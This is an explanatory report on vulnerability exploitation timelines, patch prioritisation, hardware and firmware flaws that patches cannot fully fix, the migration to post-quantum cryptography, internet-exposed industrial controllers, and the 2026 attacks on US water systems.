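Mandiant found that the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018–19, 32 days after it in 2021–22 and 5 days after it in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the first attack came an average of one day before the patch in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

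The mean had therefore already halved before language models mattered to attackers. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider even the breaches in 2025 a direct result of AI.

A mean that includes zero-days mixes two changes, and a made-up example shows how. Imagine ten exploited flaws, five of them zero-days that attackers used 20 days before the patch and five that they first used 30 days after it. The mean is

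$$\frac{5 \times (-20) + 5 \times 30}{10} = 5 \text{ days}.$$

If seven of the ten are zero-days and nothing else changes, the mean falls by ten days to −5 days, even though nobody is attacking patched flaws any faster.

A similar effect probably explains part of the real decline. The share of exploited flaws that began as zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. But attackers also became faster at using patched flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, divides the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023 into 97 zero-days and 41 that attackers first used after a patch was available. Attackers used 12% of those 41 within a day of the patch's release, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's article on the study, *Mandiant*. In earlier years,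 at least a quarter of such flaws went unused for more than six months.

All these dates are uncertain. Victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, and later investigations can reveal an earlier attack. Better detection of zero-days would also lower the mean. Google knows of 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which is not a steady rise, according to Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026).

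On a pessimistic reading of these figures, patching speed hardly matters. An organisation that installed every patch within a week instead of a month would have patched only 11 more of the 138 flaws from 2023 before the first known attack. It could not have patched 97 of the 138 in time, however quickly it acted.

But a given organisation is rarely the first to be attacked through a new flaw. Attackers tend to use a zero-day on a few chosen targets, and others start using it once the flaw is public. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch of July 2025, and three more did afterwards, one to deploy ransomware. Qualys describes the same pattern for Follina, a 2022 flaw that attackers could trigger with a Word document. Chinese-affiliated groups used it before disclosure, and ordinary criminals adopted it later. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes,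 an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after disclosure, according to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024). Much of that two-year period comes after the patch is released.

As with WannaCry, attackers sometimes strike after a flaw is disclosed but while organisations are still installing the fix. They first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, but organisations took 242 days on average to fix it. Of Qualys's 52 flaws, attackers had used 29 by the day of disclosure. The company's figures imply that attackers used another 17 before the average organisation had finished patching, and that the average organisation finished first for only six. The sample includes only flaws with a well-documented first attack, which tend to be the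 famous ones, so it is not random.

### Which flaws to fix first

Attackers are known to have used very few published flaws. In February 2026, CISA's KEV catalog contained 1,517 of the 315,354 CVEs published to that date, or 0.48%. This is a minimum, because CISA can list only the flaws it knows attackers have used. Qualys keeps a stricter count of flaws that attackers have used, that can be exploited remotely, and that have working attack code. By that count, the share rose from 0.52% of flaws disclosed in 2022 to 0.74% of those disclosed in 2025. The number rose faster, from 131 to 357, because total disclosures nearly doubled.

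Rapid7 looked only at newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity and confirmed attacks on 7 of them in 2022 and 146 in 2025. Its count rose about twentyfold, while Qualys's rose less than threefold, which suggests that the results depend heavily on what each company counted and how hard it looked. Both companies put the share of flaws attacked in 2025 below 1%.

With so few flaws in use, an organisation that patched published flaws at random would reach one on the KEV about once in every 200 attempts. Choosing by technical severity is better but still wasteful, since many severe flaws are on machines that attackers cannot easily reach. Czarniak suggests a weighted score out of 100:

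$$\text{score} = 0.2\,V + 0.4\,A + 0.4\,T,$$

where $V$ is the flaw's severity, $A$ reflects how exposed the machine is and how sensitive its data are, and $T$ reflects whether attackers are using the flaw. Consider a flaw of severity 98 on an internal machine with no sensitive data, where an attack is only theoretical. With $A$ and $T$ both at 25, it scores about 40. A flaw of severity 70 that attackers are already using, on an internet-facing machine with customer data, scores 94 and should come first. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the score is only as good as the inventory behind it.

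The KEV is also a late signal, because it lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Organisations closed 63.7 million instances, 12.1% of the total, before CISA listed the flaws in 2025. Qualys attributes these early closures to organisations deliberately predicting which flaws attackers would use, but routine monthly patching would also produce early closures, and the figures do not separate the two.

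Attackers probably use so few flaws partly because exploit developers, such as those Ablon and Bogart studied, needed weeks to build an exploit for each one. Organisations that postpone fixing the other 99.5% are relying on exploits remaining slow to build.

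## Hardware, firmware and cryptography

Patches work best on ordinary software, which an owner can replace in minutes and restore if something breaks. Flaws in the underlying equipment usually last longer. Nobody can rewrite a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. Owners can usually update firmware, the software stored inside a device that starts it and controls its parts. But a failed update can leave the device unable to start, so many owners put it off. Equipment may also stay in service for a long time, perhaps four or five years for an office laptop and decades for a controller at a factory or water utility.

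Cryptography changes slowly for a different reason. Programmers can add a new encryption method to software fairly quickly, but two machines can use it only if both support it. One old machine can therefore force the others to keep supporting the old method.

### Processors

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of most modern processors. Both come from a feature that makes processors fast. A processor starts on likely work before it knows which instruction comes next, and discards the results if they turn out to be unnecessary. The discarded work still leaves traces in parts of the chip that programs share, and a malicious program can sometimes infer another program's secrets from them. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) attributes the whole family of flaws to fundamental features that improve performance, so removing the cause completely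 would mean giving up much of the speed.

Meltdown was easier to fix than Spectre. It relied on a weakness, mainly in Intel processors, that let instructions that the processor ran ahead of time read the operating system's protected memory. Developers could block the attack by separating that memory more strictly from the memory of ordinary programs. Spectre affects more kinds of chip. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated it on Intel and AMD processors and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips, and noted that the Meltdown patch does not stop it.

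Two kinds of software change could reduce the danger from Spectre without new chips. Intel changed its microcode, a layer of updatable instructions inside the processor, to give operating systems three new controls over the processor's guessing, according to *SafeSpec* (2018). Other developers changed compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions, to add protective instructions to programs. The compiler approach came from cryptographic software, where only small, critical sections need protection. Spectre can affect almost any code, so the protection has to cover far more of it and slows programs far more.

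The measured slowdown from fixes for processor flaws varies widely. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the Meltdown patch, which at first seemed to slow computers a great deal, causes an almost negligible loss on processors with a feature that speeds up switching between separate areas of memory. Older processors without the feature lose more speed. Fixes for L1TF, a related flaw, reduce performance by up to 31% on a standard set of test programs. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a review of the first five years of countermeasures, reports a 36% performance penalty for one compiler-based fix that covers only one variant of Spectre. The review describes software-only fixes as inconsistently effective and cites an analysis that found no way to stop another variant with software alone.

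Even so, attackers do not commonly use Spectre to break into computers. *A Systematic Evaluation* judged the risk low for most users and the default software fixes probably sufficient. An attacker generally has to run code on the target's processor first, so the flaw matters most to cloud companies, whose customers share machines. It is a permanent expense for these companies, which they can reduce by buying newer processors but cannot eliminate with patches.

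### Memory chips

Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a physical weakness in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit close together in rows. A program that reads one row a great many times can disturb the neighbouring rows and change bits it has no permission to touch. By 2015 researchers had shown that a program could take control of a whole computer this way.

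*Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that the problem grows as manufacturers fit more memory onto each chip, because smaller cells are easier to disturb. Manufacturers have added defences, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites two 2018 papers describing attacks that defeated software defences, and a 2021 paper showing how the protection built into memory chips worked and how to evade it. The next generation of memory, DDR5, had stronger protection, but in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed an attack called Phoenix that worked on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. Work published in 2026 extended Rowhammer to the memory of modern graphics processors.

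One obstacle to defending against Rowhammer is that memory manufacturers do not publish the internal layout of their chips, so outside engineers cannot be sure which rows are adjacent. Saroiu and Wolman argued in 2022 that this secrecy harms defences. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) cites their paper in its re-examination of an industrial Rowhammer defence.

Software can still help a little. The Phoenix researchers stopped their attack by making the memory refresh its charges three times as often, which slowed a standard set of programs by 8.4%. The DDR5 standard of April 2024 describes a better defence, in which chips count how often each row is read and refresh its neighbours before their data is corrupted. Those counters are circuits, so an update cannot add them to memory that is already installed. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* says that nobody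 yet knows the full security implications of the defences that industry has adopted, and examines whether those defences might leak information between programs.

Rowhammer has mostly remained a laboratory attack, probably because criminals have easier methods. Its history is a reason to be cautious about claims that a new generation of chips has solved the problem.

### Hardware-protected computing

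Some newer processors encrypt a program's memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, mainly to customers who do not want to have to trust the provider. In 2025 several academic teams defeated the protection in Intel and AMD processors by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. One team's device, for the older DDR4 memory, cost about $50, and another's, for DDR5, cost less than $1,000.

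These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against that. Their position is reasonable for a company worried about criminals on the internet, but less satisfying for a customer who bought the protection because they distrust whoever holds the machine. The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new chips. Until those chips are in use, customers depend partly on the data centre's locks, cameras and staff.

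### Firmware and management controllers

A server's motherboard, drives and network cards contain firmware from many suppliers. The most powerful firmware often runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use the BMC to restart the server, see its screen or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main machine is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove the intruder.

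Fixes for this firmware involve more companies than a Windows patch does. In March 2025 AMI, which writes BMC firmware for many server brands, released a fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass the login. Each server manufacturer then had to build the fix into the firmware for its own models, test it and publish it before owners could install it. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to the KEV, the first BMC flaw on the list. Some owners may still have been waiting for their manufacturer's update then, and manufacturers may never have released one for models they no longer supported.

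Firmware updates also arrive less often than software updates. Intel publishes most of its processor and firmware fixes quarterly, while Microsoft patches Windows every month. Intel's fixes usually reach users through the computer's manufacturer, which adds further delay.

Owners of firewalls and routers also depend on the manufacturer for updates, which helps explain the long repair time that Qualys found for a flaw in Cisco equipment. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, highlights Verizon's finding that firewalls, routers, switches and VPN devices featured in 5% of breaches in the 2026 report, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. Pat Opet, the head of security at JPMorganChase, said that half the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were on devices at the edge of its network.

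AI can find flaws at this level. By March 2025 Microsoft had used its Security Copilot to help find 20 unknown flaws in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. Models have improved a great deal since then. But those bootloaders were easier to examine than most firmware, which is proprietary, because their source code is public. Processors are harder still for outsiders, who cannot see the circuit design. A chipmaker can use AI to search its own designs for flaws before manufacture, when they are still cheap to correct, but this does not fix chips already in use.

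### Controllers that are insecure by design

Many industrial controllers do not check who is sending them commands. This design dates from a time when controllers sat on isolated networks and engineers cared mainly about safety and reliability. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) points out that power grids, water plants and factories still depend on the communication protocols Modbus, from 1979, and DNP3, from 1993. A controller that uses the original version of either protocol will accept a valid command from anyone who can reach it.

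Engineers call such equipment "insecure by design", a term that came from Project Basecamp, a research project of the early 2010s. Manufacturers can patch a programming mistake to make a product work as intended. But an insecure-by-design controller already works as intended, so no patch is due, and there may not even be a CVE.

The best measurements come from Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*, which in 2022 disclosed 56 flaws in equipment from ten manufacturers. CISA (2022) issued advisories on the flaws. When the project ended a year later, the count had risen to 61 flaws and 13 manufacturers. Forescout sells products that monitor industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its method in detail.

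Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 product families for *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*. They chose products common among Forescout's customers, studied the manuals, recorded the network traffic and took the software apart to see which protections it had. A second person checked every finding. All 45 had at least one trivial vulnerability, and the researchers reported 53 CVEs in total. Manufacturers still disputed more than ten findings at the end.

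| Protection | Share of products examined |
|---|---|
| Some check on who is sending a firmware update | 51% |
| No cryptographic signature to show that firmware is genuine | 78% |
| A physical switch with separate modes for running and reprogramming | 17% |
| A signature on the control program | 0% |
| At least one security certification | 74% |

The 51% figure overstates protection because it includes products whose only check was a password built into the device. The percentages are shares of product families, not devices, so they do not show what share of the world's controllers lacks each protection.

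Buying only certified controllers may not make a utility safer. Wetzels and colleagues found certified products with flaws that the certification standards should have caught. Some manufacturers had certified only part of a product. The levels of the best-known standard also build on one another, so a login check that an auditor approved as protection against accidental misuse can later count towards protection against an attack by a state.

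Forescout also measured how much work an attacker would need. Its researchers took between one day and two person-weeks to understand a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols. Controllers run on many different operating systems, so an attacker has to repeat much of this work for each product. A small, skilled team could already manage this before language models, but the effort probably put off attackers with less skill or patience. AI could make the most difference for those attackers.

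These weaknesses are also easy to miss in the usual statistics. Forescout complains that insecure-by-design problems have not always received CVEs, and a flaw without a CVE cannot appear in the KEV catalog. In a few cases, a flaw had a public CVE but the manufacturer refused to accept the finding, so owners had no advice on what to do about it.

Manufacturers can add authentication to some of this equipment, but the change affects core functions. Forescout expected many of the flaws to stay unpatched for a significant time, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*. It later found that manufacturers often released incomplete patches, which led to new vulnerabilities. Forescout mainly advises owners to isolate the controllers and limit which machines can connect to them. Defenders have also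 been slow to apply modern protections because industrial systems are old and complex, according to *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021).

### Replacing cryptography

Almost every protection described so far depends on cryptography. It keeps passwords secret as they cross a network and lets a device check that an update came from the manufacturer. Much of this relies on public-key methods, which let two parties agree on a secret key without having met, or prove who signed a file. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use. None is known to exist, but *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the US government's migration plan, says that one may appear in the coming decade.

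US officials gave a second reason to hurry on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the affected systems. In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to quantum-resistant methods the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

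The next day NIST (2026), the agency that sets US civilian cryptography standards, said it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to concern research that Anthropic had published about those standards on 30 November. NIST's statement does not appear to address the separate discoveries that companies disclosed privately. Soghoian also reports that NIST plans to retire the older methods sooner than it had intended.

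We know from the official record that AI has found something relevant to cryptography in use and that the government does not consider it an emergency, but not how serious the discoveries are. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

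The case for moving early does not depend on the details. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years until an organisation finishes switching, and $z$ the number of years until someone can break the old method. Some data will become readable too soon if

$$x + y > z.$$

This rule comes from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. If medical records must stay secret for ten years and the system holding them switches in 2035, nine years from now, the old method has to hold for 19 years. Waiting for proof of a break is therefore too late, particularly since the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Quantum computing and AI both affect $z$, and the December announcements are a reason to assume a smaller $z$.

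Civilian agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Vought advises them to build in cryptographic agility, the ability to change methods with little disruption, for example by choosing the method in a settings file rather than in the program. They may also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Vought calls this a stopgap because it adds complexity and work.

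Software with these features could switch to the new methods fairly quickly, but some hardware cannot switch at all. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and can prove the machine's identity. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, says that most of these chips more than a couple of years old support only older methods. Some new signatures are also larger than old ones, which can strain devices with slow connections. Vought orders agencies to identify systems that cannot support the new methods and prioritize them for replacement or retirement.

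The NSA warned that equipment bought now without quantum-resistant protection could require "costly hardware replacement" later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Executive Gov reports that the US defence department wants, by the end of 2029, software that can provide quantum-resistant encryption without hardware changes. The Federal Aviation Administration has cited old equipment as a difficulty in moving air traffic control to the new encryption.

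### What AI-written patches could reach

| Layer | What new code can do | What requires new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Reduce the danger, often at a cost in speed | Removing the cause |
| Memory chips | Refresh memory more often, at a cost in speed | Adding counters for each row |
| Firmware | Fix most flaws, if the manufacturer issues the update | Replacing devices that no longer receive updates |
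| Industrial controllers | Add authentication to devices that can run it | Replacing devices too limited to run it |
| Cryptography | Change the method in most software | Replacing chips and devices that support only old methods |

AI could help most with firmware and cryptographic software, where the obstacle is often the amount of code to read and rewrite. It might also make it worthwhile to fix old products that manufacturers would otherwise abandon. But a well-designed device accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so even a good patch from anyone else is useless unless the manufacturer approves it. Many industrial controllers don't check signatures and could run unofficial patches, but few utilities would want to run such code on their pumps.

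Writing the patch may be the easiest part of fixing a controller. An AI system might add a login check to an old pump controller in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test it on that controller model, update every other machine that sends the controller commands, and find a time when the pumps can stop.

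## Critical systems reachable from the internet

Many industrial controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, so the number exposed to the public internet measures their baseline security better than the number of known flaws does.

### How surveys find industrial systems

Several companies and non-profit groups scan the whole public internet. They send each address a short request, using the protocols of industrial equipment, and record any replies. A reply often gives the device's manufacturer, model and firmware version, so they can identify the device without logging in to it.

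A reply to a scan proves only that something at the address behaves like an industrial device. It does not show who owns the device, whether a password protects its settings, or whether it runs a pump or only reports a water level. Some replies come from honeypots, decoys that researchers and defenders set up to attract and study attackers. *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), from Censys, a company that sells internet-scanning data, also warns that not every device it counts is necessarily vulnerable.

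Not every industrial device is critical. Losing the heating in an office block is usually a much smaller problem than losing a town's water pressure. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, found that two protocols, Modbus and Niagara Fox, account for about half of all exposed industrial devices. Niagara Fox belongs to a system that manages heating, lighting and door locks in commercial buildings. Censys counted about 40,200 exposed Niagara systems in March 2026.

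Surveys also miss devices. Bitsight's main count covers only industrial protocols, but newer controllers often have a built-in web server or another ordinary way in. Umbelino found that the number of devices reachable in these other ways rose slowly during 2025.

### Why the counts differ

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 internet-reachable industrial hosts worldwide in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 129,000 in 2024. Censys had earlier reported 145,000 services. Bitsight's total for 2025 is about 170,000 a month. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three scanning services on the same day and found totals ranging from 61,700 to 237,200.

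| Source | Period | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopriva, using Shadowserver | April 2024 | Devices | 61,700 |
| Kopriva, using Shodan | April 2024 | Devices | 111,100 |
| Kopriva, using Censys, narrow definition | April 2024 | Hosts | 106,200 |
| Kopriva, using Censys, broad definition | April 2024 | Hosts | 237,200 |
| Censys | 2024 | Hosts | 129,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | 134,000 |
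| Umbelino, 13 protocols | 2025 | Addresses per month | 170,000 |
| Umbelino, 15 protocols | 2025 | Addresses per month | 180,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different units. A host is a machine at one internet address, and a service is one program on it that answers requests. A controller that answers in two industrial protocols is one host but two services, so counts of 145,000 services and 129,000 hosts can both be correct. Comparing the 145,000 services with the 2026 figure of 134,000 would lead to the wrong conclusion that exposure had fallen by 8%.

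Bitsight counts the different addresses that answer during a month. Mobile networks often give a device a new address, and a controller that changes address once during the month is counted twice. Umbelino prefers monthly totals to yearly ones partly because a yearly total would count such devices even more times. This effect could explain the whole gap between the two companies. If both saw the same 134,000 devices, 36,000 address changes in a month would bring Bitsight's total to 170,000. About 94,000 of Censys's hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, and they would produce that many changes if each got a new address only about once every two and a half months.

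The two companies also look for different protocols, which greatly affects their counts. Kopriva found that Censys labelled 237,200 hosts as industrial in April 2024, but only 106,200 of them used one of the common industrial protocols. Counts differ even for a single protocol: for example, Censys found 54,770 Modbus devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300.

Decoys, known as honeypots, inflate all the totals by an unknown amount. Censys had labelled 307 of the 106,200 hosts as honeypots, and Kopriva thought the real number was probably much higher. Censys (2026) rechecked its hosts in August 2026 and removed some that it judged were probably not real industrial devices. Bitsight also filters out the honeypots it knows about.

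Censys's overall total rose by 5,000 hosts, or 4%, between 2024 and 2026, but the counts are so uncertain that this is weak evidence of a real increase. Its count of Niagara systems rose from 43,000 in June 2025 to more than 62,000 in September, then fell to about 40,000 by the following March. The company could not explain the peak, and the swing was about four times as large as the two-year increase in the overall total.

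Kopriva's long-run data are the most useful for a 2022 baseline. Shodan's count rose during 2021 and then stayed near 100,000 until April 2024. Bitsight's monthly totals peaked in January 2025 and then levelled off. These series give no sign that exposure has changed much since language models became common.

### Where the devices are and who owns them

The United States has more than 40,000 exposed hosts, or 32% of the total in Censys. Turkey is second with fewer than 10,000. The US lead partly reflects the size of its economy. When Umbelino divides each country's exposure by its industrial energy use, the US falls towards the bottom of a list of 30 countries, and Lithuania comes first by a wide margin. This measure is coarse because it makes countries with energy-intensive industry look safer than they are.

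Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Applied to the totals, those shares imply a drop from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline. Asia's share rose from 22% to 25% over the same period, which implies about 5,000 more hosts there, more than offsetting Europe's drop.

New European security rules may have helped, but Censys says its data cannot establish the cause. Bitsight's data also show that exposure in Belgium fell during 2025, by 42% for Modbus and 50% for a protocol used in smart buildings. Umbelino thinks this fits a deliberate clean-up, although exposure there through another building protocol rose by 80%.

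Roughly 70% of exposed hosts worldwide are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has barely changed in two and a half years. Pump houses, wells and substations are often unstaffed and far from a wired connection, so somebody installs a cellular modem to let engineers check on them remotely. Public records list the modem's IP address under the phone company. A researcher who finds an exposed controller can notify the phone company, but it has no authority over the controller's settings, and the utility may never hear about the exposure.

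Researchers can sometimes guess who owns an exposed controller. After the attacks of July 2026, Forescout (2026) found 15 exposed controllers in one Minnesota city. They had adjacent addresses, similar serial numbers and identical GPS coordinates. The city's water utility has 20 wells and six reservoirs or towers, so it could plausibly have 15 controllers, but the controllers' replies did not confirm that they belonged to the utility.

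In the affected cities, Forescout also found expired security certificates and abandoned servers, some of them years old, with names that suggested remote access to water systems. Some utilities had apparently lost track of their equipment.

Attackers have less need than defenders to know who owns an exposed controller. Someone who wants to disrupt American infrastructure in general can attack any device that responds, and Censys says the victims of such campaigns are often targets of opportunity. A defender who finds the same controller has no right to change its settings and must first find the owner.

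### Attacks from 2023 to spring 2026

The November 2023 attack on the water utility in Aliquippa was part of a wider campaign against controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, carried out the campaign. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) reports that the group compromised at least 75 devices.

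The Unitronics controllers were reachable from the internet and had default passwords. The attackers put an anti-Israel message on the screens and replaced some of the controllers' programs with their own. The victims were in several US states and foreign countries, according to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* calls the campaign global and likely opportunistic. It cites reports that the attackers shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line in Aliquippa.

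Censys counted 1,697 Unitronics controllers online worldwide in June 2025 and still counted 1,649 in March 2026. Over those nine months, the number fell by 39% in the US and 26% in the Netherlands but rose by 12% in Israel.

By March 2026 a more serious campaign was under way in the US. The seven agencies attribute it to an Iranian-affiliated group and think it probably escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the US and Israel. The attackers disrupted controllers in local government, water and energy. The first warning, in April, concerned equipment from the American manufacturer Rockwell Automation. By July the agencies had also seen attackers target controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

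These attackers went beyond defacing screens to change both the programs that run equipment and the readings operators see. Some of the changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. In a few cases, the campaign disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 says that the group CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several makes of controller. The group's targets included the British energy sector. Siemens, which took part in the investigation, found no previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. The attackers relied on controllers that were exposed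 to the internet and badly configured.

The targets in 2026 included food and fuel as well as water. In March, Jordan said it had stopped an Iranian attempt to spoil the country's wheat reserve by changing the temperature in its silos. In May, US officials suspected Iran-linked hackers of breaching systems that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations. Umbelino had earlier found thousands of these monitors online, most without a login.

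### The water attacks of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, American water utilities began telling the FBI that they had lost contact with some of their controllers. Attackers had reached the devices over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published three days later, says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. All the incidents the FBI had seen involved two families of Rockwell controllers. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. At least one organisation found unexplained changes to its control programs at several sites.

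CISA reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, and said the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes.

Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 water systems, and the state's IT agency called the attacks coordinated. According to Forescout, four cities confirmed effects on their operations, but none reported a decline in water quality. In Plymouth, the affected equipment included two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. The city of Braham said attackers had shut down the controls at its water plant.

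The known extent of the attacks grew during August. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) attributes that number to unnamed sources, and CISA later confirmed it. The agency also said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems in July, most commonly through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) names six of the states: Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama.

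It is unclear what counts as one system. SecureWorld's headline refers to utilities, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) refers to exposed controllers. One utility may have a dozen controllers or more, so the number of utilities targeted could be much smaller than the number of controllers. The attackers may also have targeted some systems without getting in.

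The true number of intrusions could also be higher. An operator locked out of a pump controller is likely to notice, but a small change to a program is easier to miss. According to figures Umbelino cites from Dragos, an industrial security company, fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any monitoring. In 30% of the incident-response cases from 2025, the investigation began because a person felt something was wrong.

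### How much disruption there was

According to SecureWorld, CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. SecureWorld itself describes them as largely attempts at reconnaissance and access. That description is hard to accept, since the FBI had already reported flooding and lost pressure, and locking operators out of their equipment is more than reconnaissance.

CISA's statement is easier to defend if "significant" refers to the public water supply on a regional or national scale. The agency mentioned boil-water notices in its July alert, and *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CISA acknowledged some operational disruptions. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026) summarises an NBC News report in which officials said they had no evidence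 that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe.

When water pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may issue a boil-water notice before anyone knows whether the water is contaminated. The notice still disrupts households, and it disrupts restaurants and hospitals more.

The attacks disrupted some local services but caused no known harm to health and no widespread loss of supply. The public figures do not include how many of the 100 or more systems lost service or for how long, so the total cost is hard to estimate.

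### Who was responsible

The US government has publicly attributed the spring campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group. The public evidence on who was behind the July attacks is weaker. The FBI and EPA notice does not name an attacker. CBS News reported that officials suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) also described Iran-linked groups as suspects.

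Analysts differ on how closely to connect the two campaigns. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the water attacks as Iranian and prepared over months. LevelBlue (2026), a security company, described the campaigns in early August as "at least two closely related bodies of malicious activity". Forescout saw similarities in the methods and equipment but no confirmed link.

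The spring attackers altered control programs and displays, whereas the July attackers mostly locked operators out. The agencies also listed different Rockwell models for the two campaigns. Iran remains the main suspect in the July attacks, though without public confirmation. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that Iran-linked hackers were again targeting water and energy utilities and that researchers considered the group more capable than before.

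### How many Rockwell controllers were exposed

Censys and Forescout both counted the Rockwell controllers that attackers could have reached in 2026. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) gives the count for April, and Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) updates it for late July. Forescout took its figures from Shodan.

| Date | Source | Worldwide | In the US |
|---|---|---|---|
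| March 2020 | Forescout | 7,814 | – |
| April 2026 | Censys | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| June 2026 | Forescout | 4,169 | – |
| Late July 2026 | Censys | 4,148 | – |
| 3 August 2026 | Forescout | 4,407 | 2,844 |

The two summer figures, 4,148 and 4,407, differ by about 6%, far less than the estimates for all industrial devices do. This is probably because both companies looked for one protocol and for devices that identify themselves as Rockwell products.

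Exposure fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026. The fall matters most in the United States, which is under attack and has most of the exposed controllers. Censys's count also dropped by a fifth between April and late July, after the agencies' first warning, which may have led some owners to disconnect their controllers. But Rockwell had been telling customers since 2018 not to put controllers on the internet, and several thousand were still there in August, a week after the attacks began.

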